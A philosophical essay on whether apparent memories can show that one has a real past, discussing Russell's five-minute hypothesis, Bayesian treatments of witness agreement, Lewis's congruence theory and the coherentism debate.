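# Can Memory Show That You Have a Real Past? Coherence, Reconstruction and Sceptical Hypotheses

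## What the question asks and what the rival hypotheses say

Nearly everything people believe about their own lives rests on memory. Philosophers of memory ask what entitles anyone to those beliefs. The best-known way of raising the question comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Russell saw no contradiction in supposing that the whole world came into being five minutes ago, in just the state it was then in, "with a population that 'remembered' a wholly unreal past". Everyone would have memories of a childhood that never happened.

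Russell argued that everything that makes up a memory-belief happens at the time of remembering, and that events at different times have no logically necessary connection. So the belief could exist just as it is even if the remembered event never took place, and nothing that happens now or later could disprove the five-minute hypothesis. On this argument, remembering a wedding does not logically entail that the wedding happened. The argument does not address how likely the wedding is to have happened, and Russell drew no sceptical conclusion from it. He called the hypothesis "logically tenable, but uninteresting" and used it only to analyse what happens when people remember. In the same lecture he counted knowledge of the past among his data, and thought that nobody could in practice doubt having got up that morning.

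Russell himself had once rejected the seemingly obvious premise that a memory is wholly present. In 1912, according to Thomas Baldwin's *Russell on Memory* (2001), he held that to remember something is to be directly acquainted with it. On that view the past event is a constituent of the memory, which could not exist without the event. By 1913 he was ready to limit this acquaintance to roughly the last thirty seconds, and by 1921 he had given up the idea. On his later view, as Thomas Senor describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, someone who recalls this morning's breakfast has images of the meal and a feeling of belief that the words "this happened" would express. Both the images and the feeling could occur even if there had been no breakfast.

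### Describing the evidence without assuming the past

The evidence is awkward to state fairly because "remember" often implies that the remembered event happened. In an example from Andrew Moon's *Skepticism and Memory* (2017), if Tammy never ate the taco, then Fred does not remember that she ate it. An argument that began from what people remember, in this sense, would assume its conclusion. The neutral term is "apparent memory", which means a present state that seems to record a past event, whether or not the event happened. George IV, for example, had an apparent memory of fighting at Waterloo, although he did not fight there. Moon thinks English can do without the qualifier, since people readily speak of false memories. It is still useful here because believers in a real past and sceptics can agree that apparent memories exist and disagree only about where they came from.

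The apparent memories that matter most for a personal past are episodic, meaning memories of particular events as lived through. Psychologists and philosophers contrast these with semantic memory, which is memory for facts. Matthew Frise illustrates the difference in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*. He can remember that he was born in a hospital, but he cannot remember being born in one.

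The discussion cannot leave out factual memory, though. Moon imagines a demon who plants false memories of events in someone's mind and does nothing else. The victim would still know something about the past, because stored knowledge such as a phone number or the name of a home town doesn't depend on recalling any episode. Russell's hypothesis threatens this knowledge too, because under it the stored beliefs are as new as everything else. Any serious rival to a real past has to account for both episodic and factual memory.

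### Is the five-minute hypothesis even possible?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* summarises a 1963 lecture in which Malcolm argued that Russell's hypothesis contains a hidden contradiction. If it does, nobody needs to weigh evidence against it. Malcolm held that a community whose past-tense statements were all false would not have mastered the past tense. He added that if people's apparent memories mostly agree with each other and with the records, that agreement verifies the memories, and it makes no sense to keep supposing that the past they describe never existed.

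Sydney Shoemaker gave a related argument, which Michael Tooley quotes in his *Epistemology Notes*. We would not grant that a child had learned the word "remember" unless the child's sincere statements using it were normally true. Likewise, if a translation made nearly all of a foreign language's speakers' memory claims false, we would blame the translation. Shoemaker concluded that memory beliefs could not be generally false, because beliefs that were generally false would not be memory beliefs.

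James Cornman defended the possibility of Russell's hypothesis against Malcolm. Andrew Naylor examined both men's arguments in *On remembering an unreal past* (1966) and decided against Russell. He argued that it is logically impossible for there to be both apparent memories and records of certain events if those events did not occur. If he was right, anyone who has the memories and the matching records can deduce that the events took place. Cornman replied in a two-page note, *More on mistaken memory* (1966), that Naylor had failed to defend Malcolm against two of his own objections to Malcolm.

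Naylor's conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because "record" is ambiguous in the same way as "remember". If a record must be produced by the event it records, there are no records of events that never occurred, but the sceptic will deny that we have any records. If a record is only a present object that looks like one, such as a diary, the contradiction is hard to find.

Tooley attacks the more general claim that memory must be mostly right. He suggests that one could build a machine with a randomising device in its "brain", so that on seeing a red object it usually stored a memory of some other colour. Most of its memories would then be false. He also doubts that speakers' errors would defeat a translator. Suppose a man puts a red object under the cover on his right and a green one under the cover on his left, then tells us something we translate as the reverse. Asked to fetch the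 red object, he lifts the left-hand cover, which shows that the translation was correct and his memory was wrong. Tooley also imagines people who dig in the wrong place and then admit that their memory must have misled them. He concedes that this case, though it counts against the view that memory must be generally right, does not show that memory could always be wrong, since these people have to remember what they had believed in order to take it back.

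Frise questions Malcolm's and Shoemaker's assumption that we are competent with the past tense. Even if such competence requires our statements about the past to be mostly true, the best evidence we can cite for having it is that we recall occasions when we used the past tense well. People who came into existence five minutes ago would recall such occasions too.

Baldwin offers a subtler reply on Russell's behalf, using Russell's later view that what an image means depends on its causes and effects. With no past at all, our memory images would have had no causes and so would represent nothing. A sceptic who grants that our thoughts have meaning must therefore also grant that there was a past. I think this is the best argument from meaning, but it shows very little. It requires only some past from which the images got their meaning, and that could be a past in which a creator copied them from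 people who had really lived. It also does not rule out that a single newcomer was assembled this morning in an old and competent community.

Frise reports Senor's judgement that most philosophers agree nobody has refuted Russell's hypothesis. It is reasonable to proceed as if the hypothesis is possible and to ask how the evidence bears on it.

### Three accounts of where the memories came from

Russell's version of the hypothesis is a poor one to test. Frise remarks that it seems ad hoc and uninformative, and that it has close variants. Everything might have begun six minutes ago, or the world might be as old as its tree rings and Roman ruins suggest, with only its inhabitants new. Refuting one version doesn't refute the others, so a defender of the ordinary past has to answer them all. Malcolm Acock, in *The Age of the Universe* (1983), used such alternatives to argue that the three most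 widely accepted solutions to Russell's problem all fail. Smith and Ward, in *Are we Only Five Minutes Old?*, replied that Russell's hypothesis is defective as cosmology.

Russell did not say how a population with those memories came to exist, and without an explanation we cannot tell what sort of memories to expect. Three answers cover most of the possibilities.

On the real-past hypothesis, most of a person's apparent memories come from events they lived through. We would therefore expect memories of the same event to mostly agree, to fall into a rough order, and to fit with diaries and other people's accounts. We would also expect some mistakes and gaps, because people forget and muddle things.

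On the random-origin hypothesis, the person and their apparent memories formed by chance, and the memories have no link to the events they seem to record. The extreme case in the physics literature is the Boltzmann brain, a conscious system formed by a chance fluctuation of matter. If nothing favours one arrangement over another, almost all possible sets of apparent memories are incoherent, so a coherent life story would rarely form.

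On the designed-origin hypothesis, an agent or a program supplied the apparent memories ready-made, as in a recently started simulation. The memories we should expect depend on the designer's aims and abilities. A careless designer might leave contradictions, while a skilful one who wanted the inhabitants to believe in their past would give them memories much like ours, perhaps with a few plausible lapses. The real-past hypothesis is true, however, of someone who has lived from birth inside a long-running simulation, because that person's memories derive from events they lived through.

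The question "could the world be five minutes old?" is hard to argue about partly because Russell's wording is compatible with either chance or design. Coherent memories would be surprising if chance made them, but might not be if a designer did.

### How evidence shifts the odds

Bayes's theorem, a basic result in probability theory, makes that contrast exact. In its odds form it has two ingredients. The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before the evidence in question is in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second. Multiplying them gives the new odds:

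new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, writing R for a real past, D for a designed origin and M for the apparent memories:

P(R given M) / P(D given M) = [P(R) / P(D)] × [P(M given R) / P(M given D)]

Suppose a woman at a party wonders whether a stranger is an old schoolmate, and puts the odds at 1 to 100. Then he hums the school song, which she thinks is ten times as likely from a schoolmate as from anybody else. The likelihood ratio is 10, and 1/100 × 10 = 1/10, so the odds are now 1 to 10. The song is good evidence that he is a schoolmate, but it raises the probability only from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so he is still probably a stranger.

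If the song had been equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed. The same holds if a designer was certain to produce exactly the memories that a real past would produce, however many memories we have and however well they agree. Only the prior odds could then favour one hypothesis over the other.

The theorem also shows why Russell's hypothesis gains no advantage by stipulating that the world began exactly as it was, memories and all. The stipulation gives our apparent memories a probability of 1, which no ordinary theory of the past can match, but it also lowers the hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose that a creation process could have yielded any of a million populations, all equally likely. The hypothesis "some population began five minutes ago" gives our memories a probability of one in a million. The hypothesis "exactly this population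 began five minutes ago" gives them a probability of 1, but its prior probability is only a millionth of the general hypothesis's. Multiplying the prior by the probability of our memories gives the same result for both, so writing the evidence into the hypothesis after looking at it doesn't make it more probable than the general one.

Richard Brandt, arguing in 1955 that most memory beliefs must be true, dismissed a hypothesis like Russell's as a fantasy with no evidential foundation. Frise objects that the hypothesis needs no evidence beyond its fit with the data. Frise is right that this fit is enough to make it a rival, but fit concerns only the likelihood. Brandt's dismissal is easier to defend as a claim that the hypothesis has a low prior. Whether anyone can justify a low prior for such hypotheses without relying on memory is a hard question that Bayes' theorem does not settle.

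### What would count as establishing a past

"Establish" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about memory are sometimes just using different ones.

"Show" can mean "prove". If Russell's point about logic is right, apparent memories prove nothing about earlier events, and adding more of them does not help. "Show" can also mean "make highly probable". This second sense concerns odds, since evidence can favour a real past by a huge factor without excluding the alternatives. Tooley sets out the sceptic's reason for thinking that memory cannot show a real past even in this sense. Inferring past events from present states by ordinary generalisation requires a rule connecting events at different times, and finding such a rule seems to require information about different times, which only memory supplies.

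"Show" can also mean entitle someone to believe. Most people have never compared a real past with a rival hypothesis, yet they do not seem unreasonable for believing that they had breakfast. The philosopher Sven Bernecker has defended a view of this kind about knowledge, which Frise explains with the example of a table. A table can count as flat even if it looks bumpy under a microscope, because those bumps are not relevant. Similarly, a person might know that Plato taught Aristotle by ruling out the relevant alternatives, such as that Socrates alone taught him, without being able to rule out Russell's hypothesis. The result is odd, as Frise says, because one would know things about the past without knowing that there was a past. But he also warns that failing to disprove scepticism about memory is not the same as having no reason to believe anything about the past.

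The word "past" is also ambiguous. The claim that some past existed is weak, since it would be true even if the world were five minutes old. A stronger claim is that the particular events someone seems to remember happened. Even then, they may not have happened to that person. If someone copied a dead woman's memories into a newly made body, the new person might have an accurate apparent memory of the woman's wedding, but on most views the new person was never married. Shoemaker (1970) discussed the related question of whether a person could remember an incident fully and accurately and yet be wrong about having been the one who did it.

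The real-past hypothesis requires that most of the events a person seems to remember happened and that the person lived through them. George IV could therefore misremember fighting at Waterloo and still have a real past.

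## How agreement among memories raises their probability

Any single apparent memory may be false, as George IV's memory of Waterloo was. But people trust a memory more when other memories support it. A woman who seems to remember a summer job in a bakery will be more confident that she had the job if she also seems to remember the early buses, the heat of the ovens and the manager's name. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis built a theory of memory knowledge around this effect in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), and philosophers who discuss coherence and probability still start from it.

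### Lewis's theory

Lewis thought that every prediction rests on past experience, which can no longer be inspected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he held that a person can be certain only of what they now sense and what they now seem to remember. Lewis made two claims to get from these present states to the past. The first is that whatever someone seems to remember is credible to some degree just because they seem to remember it, though this initial credibility may be slight. The second is that apparent memories, along with the beliefs that depend on them, can support one another until the best supported are close to certain. He called this mutual support "congruence". According to Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002), he avoided the word "coherence" to keep his distance from the British idealists and their coherence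 theory of truth.

Lewis's model was a group of unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same detailed story. Each report is weak evidence by itself, and the story may be unlikely to begin with. But truthful witnesses would naturally agree, while false witnesses have a vast number of stories to choose from. It would be an extraordinary accident if several of them chose the same one. Lewis compared it to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

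Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must not have conferred, because unreliable reporters can make their stories agree whether or not they are true. Each report must also have some credibility of its own. A novel or a daydream can be perfectly coherent, but nobody takes that as a sign that its events happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a related objection to relying on coherence alone: for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be equally coherent systems that contradict it. The woman from the bakery could invent a dozen consistent accounts of her youth. On Lewis's theory, she has some reason to believe one of them because she seems to remember it.

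### What congruence is

Lewis calls a set of statements congruent if each becomes more probable when you assume all the others. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns a gun of the type the robber used, and deposited a large sum the next day. None of these statements follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely given them, so the set is congruent.

Olsson shows that sets that plainly don't hang together can also meet the definition. Take four statements about a murder suspect: he is a student, he likes to party, he is in his eighties, and he likes to watch birds. In this town, the people who like to party are exactly the students, the people who watch birds are exactly the octogenarians, and very few people are both students and octogenarians. Suppose the town has 1,000 inhabitants, including 100 students and 100 octogenarians, with one person who is both. The probability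 that the suspect is a student is 0.1. It rises to 1 given the other three statements, because only students like to party. Each of the other statements also rises in probability from 0.1 to 1 given the rest, so the set is congruent. Yet learning only that the suspect is in his eighties lowers the probability that he is a student from 0.1 to 0.01.

Memories could be congruent in this unhelpful way too. A man might have many memories of growing up in Lima and just as many of growing up in Leeds. The memories within each set would support each other, but the two childhoods would hardly fit together.

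Philosophers have tried to improve on Lewis's yes-or-no test by measuring how coherent a set is. One measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's 1999 measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities, so 1 means no support either way and a higher number means mutual support. For the suspect above, the first measure gives 0.005 out of a possible 1, which seems about right, while Shogenji's gives 10, well on the coherent side. But the first measure can mislead when sets differ in size. Olsson imagines two people who both report that a die came up one, and then a hundred people of whom 99 report a one and the last reports "one or two". The pair scores higher, although the hundred reports are better evidence. In a 2005 book, Olsson argued that no measure guarantees that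 a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, a review of that book, replied that Shogenji's measure does guarantee this if the prior probability of each statement is held fixed. Schubert (2012), in *Coherence reasoning and reliability*, found that Shogenji's is the only measure on which more coherence always makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable, for any finite number of witnesses who give equivalent reports. However, these measures depend only on what the statements say, so fiction can score as high as a true account, and how much the agreement is worth as evidence depends on how the reports came about.

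### Two witnesses and a number plate

Probability theorists have long worked on the question of how far to believe witnesses who agree. Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, begins with George Boole's answer, which covers questions with two possible answers. If one witness is right with probability p and the other with probability q, they will agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. So the probability that they are right, given that they agree, is

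pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

When two witnesses who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree on a statement, the probability that it is true is 0.69. If each is right only 10 per cent of the time, the probability is about 0.01, so their agreement makes the statement less credible than one report would.

Two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must give the same answer. But most memories concern questions with more than two possible answers. If two people glimpse a car's number plate and both get the last digit wrong, they will probably name different digits. Huemer's 1997 formula, which van Cleve reports, allows for this. Suppose there are n possible answers, equally probable at the start, and exactly one is right. Each witness gives the right answer with probability p, and a witness who is wrong is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. Both witnesses answer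 X.

If X is right, the probability that both give it is p × p, or p². If X is wrong, a witness gives it only by making an error, which has probability 1 − p, and by hitting on X among the n − 1 wrong answers. So each gives X with probability (1 − p)/(n − 1), and both do with probability (1 − p)²/(n − 1)². Before anyone spoke, X had a probability of 1/n and the other answers together had (n − 1)/n. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability w that X is right:

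w = (1/n)p² / [(1/n)p² + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − p)²/(n − 1)²]

Multiplying the top and bottom by n(n − 1) leaves

w = (n − 1)p² / ((n − 1)p² + (1 − p)²)

With ten possible digits and witnesses who are right 30 per cent of the time, w is 0.81/1.30, or 0.62, so the digit they agree on is probably right even though each witness is usually wrong. With a hundred possible answers and the same witnesses, w is 8.91/9.40, or 0.95. (Van Cleve prints 0.86 for this case, but the formula does not give that figure.) But if p is exactly 1/n, so that the witnesses do no better than guessing, w is also 1/n and their agreement does not raise the probability that they are right.

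A third witness who gives the same digit raises the probability from 0.62 to 0.86. Each report is 0.3 ÷ (0.7/9), or about 3.86, times as likely if the digit is right as if it is wrong. The odds start at 1 to 9, and under the odds form of Bayes's theorem, each independent report multiplies them by this ratio.

We can apply this to memory by treating each apparent memory as a witness. The woman might recall the bakery manager introducing himself as Colin, and separately recall the name on his badge. She could have misremembered the name in many different ways, so if both memories give "Colin", their agreement is strong evidence that they are correct.

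Two assumptions limit what the formula can do here. The first is that errors scatter evenly. Suppose instead that half of each witness's errors land on the digit 7, perhaps because people expect to see it. Two reports of 7 then lower its probability from 0.1 to about 0.08. Errors of memory may well cluster this way if people fill gaps with whatever usually happens. The second assumption is that one of the n answers is right. A real number plate has some last digit, and a real manager has some name, but on Russell's five-minute hypothesis there was no manager. The formula can't assess that possibility because it only compares different accounts of what happened.

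### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Laurence BonJour argued that Lewis's own example shows that the witnesses don't need any initial credibility, which Lewis had thought they needed. He made the argument in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), where he defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together and not by any foundation. He thought that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as "the only available explanation", even if they are habitual liars.

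Saying that apparent memories have "no initial credibility" can mean that each is no more likely to be true than false, or that each is no more likely to be true than a random guess. BonJour is right that agreement can raise their probability in the first case, but not in the second. Lewis wrote that anything a person seems to remember is "just a little more probable" than what is incompatible with it. Van Cleve takes this to mean that an apparent memory must be more likely true than false (p above 0.5), but Huemer's formula shows that this is unnecessary. Suppose witnesses lie nine times out of ten, and a question has a hundred possible answers. If two of them independently agree, the probability that they are right is 0.55, and if three agree, it is 0.93. Habitual liars can therefore corroborate one another, provided they don't all favour the same lie. But these liars still give the right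 answer ten times as often as someone guessing at random would.

The other possible meaning is that a report leaves the probability of its content exactly where it was. BonJour's claim is then false. Huemer proved it in 1997 for witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson proved a more general version in 2002. Let A be the statement and let E1 and E2 be two reports of it, with no probability equal to 0 or 1. The proof needs two assumptions:

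- Each report is worthless alone: P(A given E1) = P(A), and P(A given E2) = P(A).
- The reports are conditionally independent: given that A is true, one report makes the other neither more nor less likely, and the same holds given that A is false.

By Bayes's theorem, P(A given E1) = P(A) × P(E1 given A) / P(E1). Since this equals P(A), it follows that P(E1 given A) = P(E1). If the report is as likely when A is true as it is overall, it must be just as likely when A is false, so P(E1 given not-A) = P(E1) too. The same goes for E2. Conditional independence lets us multiply:

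P(E1 and E2 given A) = P(E1) × P(E2) = P(E1 and E2 given not-A)

So the two reports together are as likely if A is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so P(A given E1 and E2) = P(A). Each further worthless report also multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of them changes the probability of A.

Olsson's version covers reports that fit together but differ in content. Suppose Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. If neither report is evidence for its own content, and the witnesses are independent, the two reports together do not change the probability that Robert is an armed professional criminal. This matters for memory because memories seldom repeat each other exactly.

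*Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021) gives an example that makes the result less surprising. Tim and Tam both watch for an event, but each tosses a coin to decide whether to say it happened. Both coins land heads, so both say it did. Their agreement is no evidence that the event happened, because the coins determined their reports.

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case that seems to support BonJour's claim that agreement can make reports credible even when none is credible on its own. There are ten suspects, each with a 0.1 probability of guilt. Twenty witnesses who have not conferred all name Smith, and we have as much reason to think each one a liar as a truth-teller. It would be absurd to leave Smith's probability of guilt at 0.1. But Roche reports that Olsson and Shogenji have both pointed out that each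 of these witnesses already has some credibility. A truth-teller can name only the guilty person, while a liar can name any of the other nine suspects. A witness who is equally likely to be either therefore names the guilty person half the time, compared with one time in ten for someone guessing. The first such witness raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.9. The reports would have no individual credibility only if each witness were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Cases like this probably explain much of the appeal of BonJour's claim, because the witnesses' individual credibility is easy to overlook.

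### Ways round the proof

Huemer later decided that his own proof didn't refute coherentism. In *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derived a general condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can still raise the probability of what they report. The coherentist has to give up the assumption that the sources are conditionally independent. Instead, as Huemer explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 paper, once the first witness has asserted A, the second must be more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false.

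Two warning lamps can meet this condition. Each lights up half the time, whether or not there is a fire, so one lit lamp is no evidence of a fire. But if there is a fire, the lamps either both light or both stay dark, and if there is no fire, they light independently of each other. The probability that both are lit is therefore 1/2 if there is a fire and 1/4 if there isn't, so two lit lamps double the odds of a fire even though neither is evidence on its own.

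However, the odds of a fire also double when both lamps are dark. Huemer found that this happens in every such case. If individually worthless reports can jointly support A, then A is also supported when neither witness asserts it. This would be bizarre for memory, because a man's lack of any memories of a childhood trip to Egypt would be some evidence that he went.

In the 2011 paper Huemer therefore revised the other assumption too. He suggested that a report has no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not assert A. This removes the odd result, but Lewis's point still stands. Someone who has heard only the first witness doesn't yet know whether the second will agree, so for them the probability of A is an average over the two possibilities. If agreement would raise the probability and a lack of agreement would leave it unchanged,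 the average is already higher than it was before the first witness spoke. The first report is therefore evidence for A by itself, which is all Lewis required. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible. In his 2006 review he had remarked that it is no clearer how a coherentist could justify the new condition than how one could justify independence and individual credibility together.

Roche defends BonJour by interpreting him as saying that a report has no credibility when its content has a probability of 0.5 given the report, and negative credibility when that probability is lower. With ten suspects, a report that Smith is guilty can have no credibility in this sense and still raise the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, so the proof doesn't apply. Roche adds that coherentists can accept credibility in the probabilistic sense, because they deny only that a belief can be justified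 without other beliefs as reasons. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no idea that he is one and who comes to believe that the president is in New York. Coherentists count Norman's belief as unjustified even though it is probably true.

This position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that agreement can make reports credible when none of them has any credibility on its own. Olsson took that idea to be the difference between BonJour's theory and Lewis's. BonJour has since become a foundationalist.

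Poston instead gives up the probabilistic framework and uses ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard. You list the evidence and the hypotheses, note which hypotheses explain which items and which conflict, and then accept some statements and reject others so as to respect as many of these connections as possible. The results fit the pattern BonJour described. With one witness of unknown reliability, "truthful" and "misleading" each score 2, so the report doesn't settle which is true. With two witnesses who agree and have had no observed contact, accepting that both are truthful and independent gets the best score, 12.

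The rival story, in which both witnesses are misleading and have colluded, has 11 of Poston's connections, only one fewer than its competitor. The difference comes from the evidence that nobody saw the witnesses in contact, which independence explains and collusion does not. Without that evidence, the two stories tie. Memories in one person's head can easily influence one another, so Poston's model helps much less with memory than with witnesses.

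Poston also offers a diagnosis that does not depend on ECHO. The proof treats the witnesses as worthless both before and after they agree, whereas a reasonable person who finds that strangers tell the same story would start to think them reliable. People surely do react that way, but they can come to think the witnesses reliable only if they already gave that possibility some weight, and in the case of Tim and Tam they give it none. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues for a further exception, that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

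### How much credibility is enough?

Lewis was right that independent memories need some initial credibility before their agreement can raise their probability. He thought the degree of credibility was "hardly assignable" but that "it does not need to be assigned", because enough congruence would make up for low initial credibility.

Olsson argues that this is a mistake, and that Lewis contradicted himself by admitting in the same passage that a lower starting point requires more congruence. Huemer's formula, extended to more reports, shows how much the starting point matters. The table gives the probability that an answer is correct when independent memories agree on it and there are ten possible answers.

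| Chance that each memory is right | One memory | Two agree | Three agree | Ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | over 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |

In any one column, the memories agree perfectly in every row, and the results run from near 0 to near 1. Lewis could correctly reply that with any value above 0.10, the probability will reach any level you like if enough memories agree. But at 0.11 it takes 49 independent memories of the same detail to reach a probability of 0.95, and at 0.101 it takes 465. Someone who knows only that her memories are a little better than chance cannot tell whether she has enough of them. Olsson concludes that Lewis's theory leads to a scepticism Lewis would not have accepted.

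Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, examined this part of Lewis's theory. They found his negative claim, that agreement is useless without individual credibility, correct apart from a slight flaw in how he defined independence. He required only that one report should not make another more likely if the story is false, and set no condition for when it is true. The warning lamps meet that requirement. His positive claim is that agreement can make memories probable enough for "rational and practical reliance". They found that the strong version of this claim, which Lewis needs, depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities have equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

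Such a rule would help because it would give memories a definite and quite generous initial credibility even when you know nothing about their reliability. If you have no idea whether a memory is accurate or inaccurate, and give each possibility a probability of one half, you get the same figures as for the witnesses against Smith, which are 0.5 after one report and 0.9 after two.

But the rule gives different results depending on which possibilities you list. Someone equally ignorant might say that she has no reason to expect a memory to give one of the ten answers rather than another, whatever the truth is. If she gives each answer a probability of one tenth, memory has no initial credibility, and agreement among memories cannot make what they report more probable. Neither way of dividing the possibilities is obviously right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis rejected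 the rule, citing the earlier American philosopher Charles Peirce, so he could not have used it anyway.

Lewis also needed memories to be independent of one another, but he did not argue that they are. In his review, Huemer calls this assumption "particularly problematic" for memory, since someone who remembers one thing, rightly or wrongly, becomes more likely to remember other things that fit it. He still suggests that Lewis may have achieved something worthwhile, because if the sceptic has to show that memory beliefs cannot be justified, it may be enough to describe how they could be. That is a fair defence against a sceptic who says that weak memories could never together justify a belief, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know how probable her own past is.

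### Memories support one another only through general laws

Van Cleve thinks that Lewis's theory needs a stronger starting point for two other reasons. One is that agreement among reports counts as evidence only if the reports really occur. If we suspected that the courtroom and its witnesses were part of a dream, the witnesses' agreement would be weak evidence. Likewise, the woman's apparent memories of the bakery can support each other only if she has them. Van Cleve argues that she must have strong justification, perhaps enough for knowledge, for believing that she has them before their coherence can support them. Lewis would have agreed, since he counted such facts about one's present state of mind as certain.

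The other reason is more fundamental, and van Cleve takes it from Russell. The witnesses in Huemer's formula all say the same thing, whereas memories usually fit together more loosely. Van Cleve imagines someone who seems to remember seeing a skunk last night, smelling a skunk, and leaving the lid on the garbage can, and who now sees the can on its side and trash strewn about. Each of these makes the others more probable. The memory of the smell supports the memory of the sighting because skunks smell, and a person who didn't know this would see no connection. "It is only by assuming laws that one fact can make another probable", Russell wrote in 1948. Van Cleve thinks that strict laws may be too strong a requirement, and that rough generalisations are enough.

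People learn such generalisations from remembered cases, which is the difficulty that Tooley's sceptic raised. If apparent memories give knowledge only with the help of coherence, coherence depends on generalisations, and generalisations depend on knowledge from memory, then nobody can gain knowledge from memory at all. Russell concluded that memory must be a premise of knowledge, and that we accept some facts "solely because they are remembered". Van Cleve likewise concludes that an apparent memory must be able to give knowledge by itself, if it is true and nothing counts against it, so the slight credibility that Lewis allowed it is too little. The only alternative Van Cleve sees is that coherence and the laws behind it can help apparent memories give knowledge whether or not the person knows about them.

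The argument shows that coherence cannot come first, but it is less clear that each memory must be strong enough for knowledge. Russell and van Cleve assume that a generalisation must be known before it can connect two memories, but a merely probable one can also connect them, though more weakly. Someone who is fairly inclined to think that skunks smell can take a memory of the smell as some support for a memory of the animal. Several such pairs of memories would make the generalisation more probable, which would strengthen the support within each pair. Susan Haack's comparison of justification to a crossword, which van Cleve mentions, fits this well, because a solver can pencil in two doubtful answers and become confident of both when they agree on the letter they share.

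This reply only works for a person who starts out with some inclination to expect patterns. Someone who gave every possible sequence of past events the same probability would think a skunk no more likely to come with a smell than without one. Her next memory of a smell would not support her next memory of a skunk, however many memories of skunks and smells she already had.

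## Where the first trust in memory could come from

Agreement makes what people seem to remember more probable only if each memory is already more reliable than guesswork. Checking whether it is also relies on memory. The woman who seems to remember the bakery could dig out old payslips, telephone the manager, and count how often her memory had been right, but by the tenth check she would depend on memory for the results of the first nine. A written tally wouldn't remove this dependence, because she would have to remember what the marks stand for.

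Any long argument for the reliability of memory must itself rely on memory. Brandt, for example, thought that only a mostly accurate memory could explain why we have so many beliefs about the past that fit together. Frise objects in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody can survey all those beliefs at once. We go through a few at a time and rely on memory for the earlier ones, so Brandt needs memory to establish the data that he wants its reliability to explain. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid made a similar objection to David Hume, who claimed to find "by experience" that impressions return later as ideas. Reid replied that "All experience supposes memory" (quoted by Senor in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hume could not have found that impressions return unless he remembered the original ones.

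The circle does not show that memory is untrustworthy. To reach that conclusion, a sceptic must also claim that anyone without a non-circular reason to think memory works has a reason to think it doesn't (Frise and McCain 2020, *Forgetting memory skepticism*). That claim is doubtful because, as Frise says elsewhere, having no reason to believe that memory is reliable may require only that we stay neutral. But neutrality would not supply the initial credibility that Lewis's theory needs.

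### An argument short enough to hold in mind

The economist Roy Harrod (1942), in *Memory*, looked for an argument so short that nobody would need memory to keep track of it. People experience a brief stretch of time together, called the specious present, rather than a single instant. Harrod thought we often make a prediction and see it come true within that stretch. When lightning flashes, we expect the flash to end and the furniture to stay, and both expectations come true at once. Harrod argued that we would have no grounds for expecting such different things of lightning and furniture unless memory carried information about the past.

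In a later book, *Foundations of Inductive Logic*, Harrod estimated how strong this evidence could be. Tooley quotes the passage in *Knowledge of the Past*, a chapter of his *Epistemology Notes*. A man sits in a small room, which he sees as about ten thousand small patches. He predicts that four patches on the ceiling will move and that the rest will stay still. He is right, because the four are flies that have been moving for some time. There are about 416 million million ways of choosing four patches from ten thousand. (Harrod wrote "four hundred billion", using the old British billion of a million million.) If the man's memories were no guide to the past, he had no reason to pick those four, but if they were a guide, his success was quite likely.

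Harrod then extended the argument to memory in general. If the memories behind such predictions are probably accurate, the man can use them to learn about earlier moments, which contain more successful predictions. He can treat these as a sample and generalise from it.

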